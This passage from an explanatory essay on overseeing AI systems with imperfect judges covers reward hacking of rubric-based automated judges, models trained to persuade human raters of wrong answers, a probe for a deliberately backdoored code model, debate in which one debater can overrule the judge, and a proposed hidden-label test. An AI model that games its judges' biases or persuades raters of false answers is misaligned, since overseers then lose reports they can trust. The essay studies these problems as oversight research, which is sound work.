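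| Share of good reports, using the old error rates | 75% | 87.5% |
| True share of good reports | 75% | 67% |

The reports have become worse, but both the approval rate and the corrected estimate have risen. The figures are invented, though the rise in accepted bad reports is about as large as the one Wen and colleagues measured in their reading task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains such changes by treating an automated judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases, and noise. Training can raise the score by appealing to the biases while quality stays the same or falls.

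Each verdict also becomes weaker evidence. If the judges' errors are independent, it would now take about 41 judges on average, instead of about eight, to go from even odds to 20-to-1 odds that a good report is good.

The organiser can recalibrate by having experts label a sample of the new reports, but the judges then add little to the experts' labels. If experts label 300 reports at random, the share they label good estimates the true share with a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. If the organiser uses those labels only to re-estimate s and f, the corrected approval rate has a standard error of about 13 points. Even when combined with the experts' labels in the best way, unlimited verdicts from the judges would improve the estimate only as much as about 12 more expert labels would, compared with about 69 before training.

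Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, found a similarly small benefit with real data. They used GPT-4o-mini as an automated judge of systems that search for documents before answering a question. The judge approved 88% to 94% of correct answers, but also 32% to 43% of wrong ones. For one system, 200 trusted labels gave a 95% interval for its accuracy that was 12.5 percentage points wide. Adding 5,000 of the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval only to 11.5 points, about as much as 35 more trusted labels would have.

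The judge may have been better than these figures suggest. An answer counted as right only if it exactly matched the reference answer, so some of the answers the judge approved may have been marked wrong only because they were worded differently. The answers were also far shorter than a report, and a newer model might judge them better.

Combining an automated judge's labels with very few expert labels can give an estimate too imprecise to use. In the Redpine evaluation, an automated judge assessed answers to 179 questions and found that one version's answers covered 10 percentage points more of the expected claims than another's. All the experts labelled both versions' answers to 22 of the questions. Combining their labels with the judge's gave an estimated difference of 15.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 33.0.

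Organisers can save expert time by recalibrating only when the judges' error rates seem to have changed. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the automated judge used for training and a stronger model from a different family both grade the model being trained every 20 steps. A fixed bias in either judge cannot explain why one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, so a growing gap is a warning that error rates may have changed. However, the gap does not measure the quality of the answers, and it may not appear if the answers mislead both judges.

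In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train the judge along with the system and keep adjusting the rewards for both. This reduced hallucinations by as much as 52% on programming problems, where people can run a program to see whether it works. A flood report can't be tested that way, so the rewards would have to depend on someone's verdict, and the system could learn to exploit that person's errors too.

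### The UK agenda on systematic human error

In its research agenda, AISI asks how to train a system well on verdicts from people who know less than it does. AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory discover. The agenda's open questions include whether to give more weight to confident verdicts, whether judges should pool or discuss their opinions, and how long they should spend on each verdict.

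Giving confident verdicts more weight could be risky when a system has learned to persuade. In Wen and colleagues' study, training the system made raters more often highly confident that a wrong answer was right, so weighting by confidence would have given their mistakes more influence.

Another question in the agenda is whether some signal could help a non-expert tell which of an AI system's answers to trust, much as people judge experts by their tone and confidence. One possible source is the model's internal activity, which Wen and colleagues tried reading with a probe. The probe had almost perfectly detected a model that researchers had deliberately built to write flawed code on a certain cue, but it did no better than chance at identifying wrong answers from the models that had learned to persuade raters.

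### Letting a debater overrule the judge

In a post from UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, suggests a way to allow for judges' errors without knowing where those errors are.

Irving considers a kind of debate in which two AI systems break a large question into smaller ones, and a person answers some of the small ones. He assumes that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution. One system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all the questions and replace the person's answers to them with any answers he likes.

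If the person is wrong on no more than that fraction of questions, Bob can correct exactly those answers, so Alice cannot win by relying on the person's mistakes. If both debaters are perfectly capable, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives whatever Bob overrules.

Suppose ε is 1% and Alice has three separate arguments for the flood wall. Each depends on a different kind of question, and each kind makes up 0.5% of all questions. Bob can overrule the answers to two kinds, but the third argument still stands. With only two arguments, Alice would lose even if the person had answered every question correctly.

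Bob's set could be far too large to list. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The organiser can test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't overrule too many.

A commenter on the post objects that nobody can measure ε if the questions have no known answers. A reply suggests spending more on some of the questions, for example by giving a team of experts extra time, and using the more accurate answers to learn about ε. Those answers would serve as a calibration set, but they would not reveal errors that the team shares with the judge. The same reply also suggests raising ε until it starts to interfere with useful work and then lowering it a little, though it says "this option isn't amazing". That would set ε by what the developer can tolerate, which may be lower than the judge's true error rate.

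The other difficulty is that ε depends on which questions people are asked. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters would ask them. People might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but a debater who benefits from their mistakes could ask mostly about that 1%.

If ε refers to ordinary questions, it is easier to believe that people rarely err, but Bob may be too powerful. The questions that matter to a debate about one flood wall are a tiny share of all the questions people answer, so Bob could overrule every one of them and defeat even a sound argument. If ε refers to the debate's own questions, Bob can overrule only a few of them, but the organiser has to believe that people rarely err on questions the debaters chose in order to win. Irving points out that organisers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but how often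 people answer them wrongly remains an assumption.

### Parts that still need judgment

Debate and similar methods depend on people answering the smaller questions well and on someone combining the answers correctly. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Irving, argue that both may be difficult. They discuss plans to have AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe.

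Some of the smaller questions would still need judgment. An organiser can check whether an experiment's code ran, but someone also has to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake could undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment. A flood report raises similar questions, such as whether rainfall records from the next valley apply to the town. Dividing the work is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question whether this is true of the hardest safety research.

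Combining the answers is difficult when pieces of evidence could all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe but rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose, using invented figures, that each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the system is safe and 30% if it is not. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results are about 59,000 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result even for an unsafe system. The ten results are then only about ten times as likely from a safe system.

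Each paper in this example may be correct within its own scope, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem. Someone has to notice that the papers share a theory and estimate how likely that theory is to be wrong. Debate, as Irving and his co-authors first described it, breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument and has no satisfactory way to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

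Bowkis and colleagues also expect training on human approval to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. They give arguments and examples but don't measure how often this happens. The problem is less severe where later events reveal errors. Engineers can compare a flood report's forecasts with the next few years of rainfall and improve their methods, but a developer might discover only after deploying a dangerous system that its safety assessment was wrong.

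### A test with hidden expert labels

Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that experts can supervise but non-experts cannot, so that the experts' verdicts can serve as ground truth. Researchers could use such tasks to find out whether a learned model of rater error works on open-ended answers:

1. Collect 900 AI-written legal memos. Three specialist lawyers independently mark each one as sound or unsound and list its faults. The researchers use 300 of these memos for calibration and hide the lawyers' labels for the other 600.
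2. Ten people without legal training judge each memo. They give a verdict, their confidence, and answers to a rubric.
3. A program uses the calibration memos to learn how these judgments depend on whether a memo is sound, on its length, style and topic, and on errors that the judges share. It then estimates the probability that each hidden memo is sound.
4. The researchers repeat the test with memos from a system trained to win non-experts' approval. They first use the old error model, and then update it with 50, 100 or 200 new expert labels.

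Researchers should compare the error model with a majority vote, a method that uses only the judges' agreement, and a rule that accepts every memo. They should also compare it with a program trained on the 300 expert labels without the non-experts' judgments. If that program does equally well, the non-experts' judgments did not improve the result.

With 600 hidden memos, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy between two methods that disagree on a fifth of the memos. If each lawyer spent half an hour on each memo, the first three steps would take 1,350 hours of expert time. The lawyers would disagree about some memos, so the researchers should also report each method's accuracy on the memos where all three lawyers agreed.

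No published study seems to have tested whether models of rater error can support the oversight of open-ended work. *The RAT* models a judge's errors, but the judge is a language model and the answers are short. Mao had people judge open-ended questions, but they agreed too little for their judgments to serve as ground truth for testing an error model.
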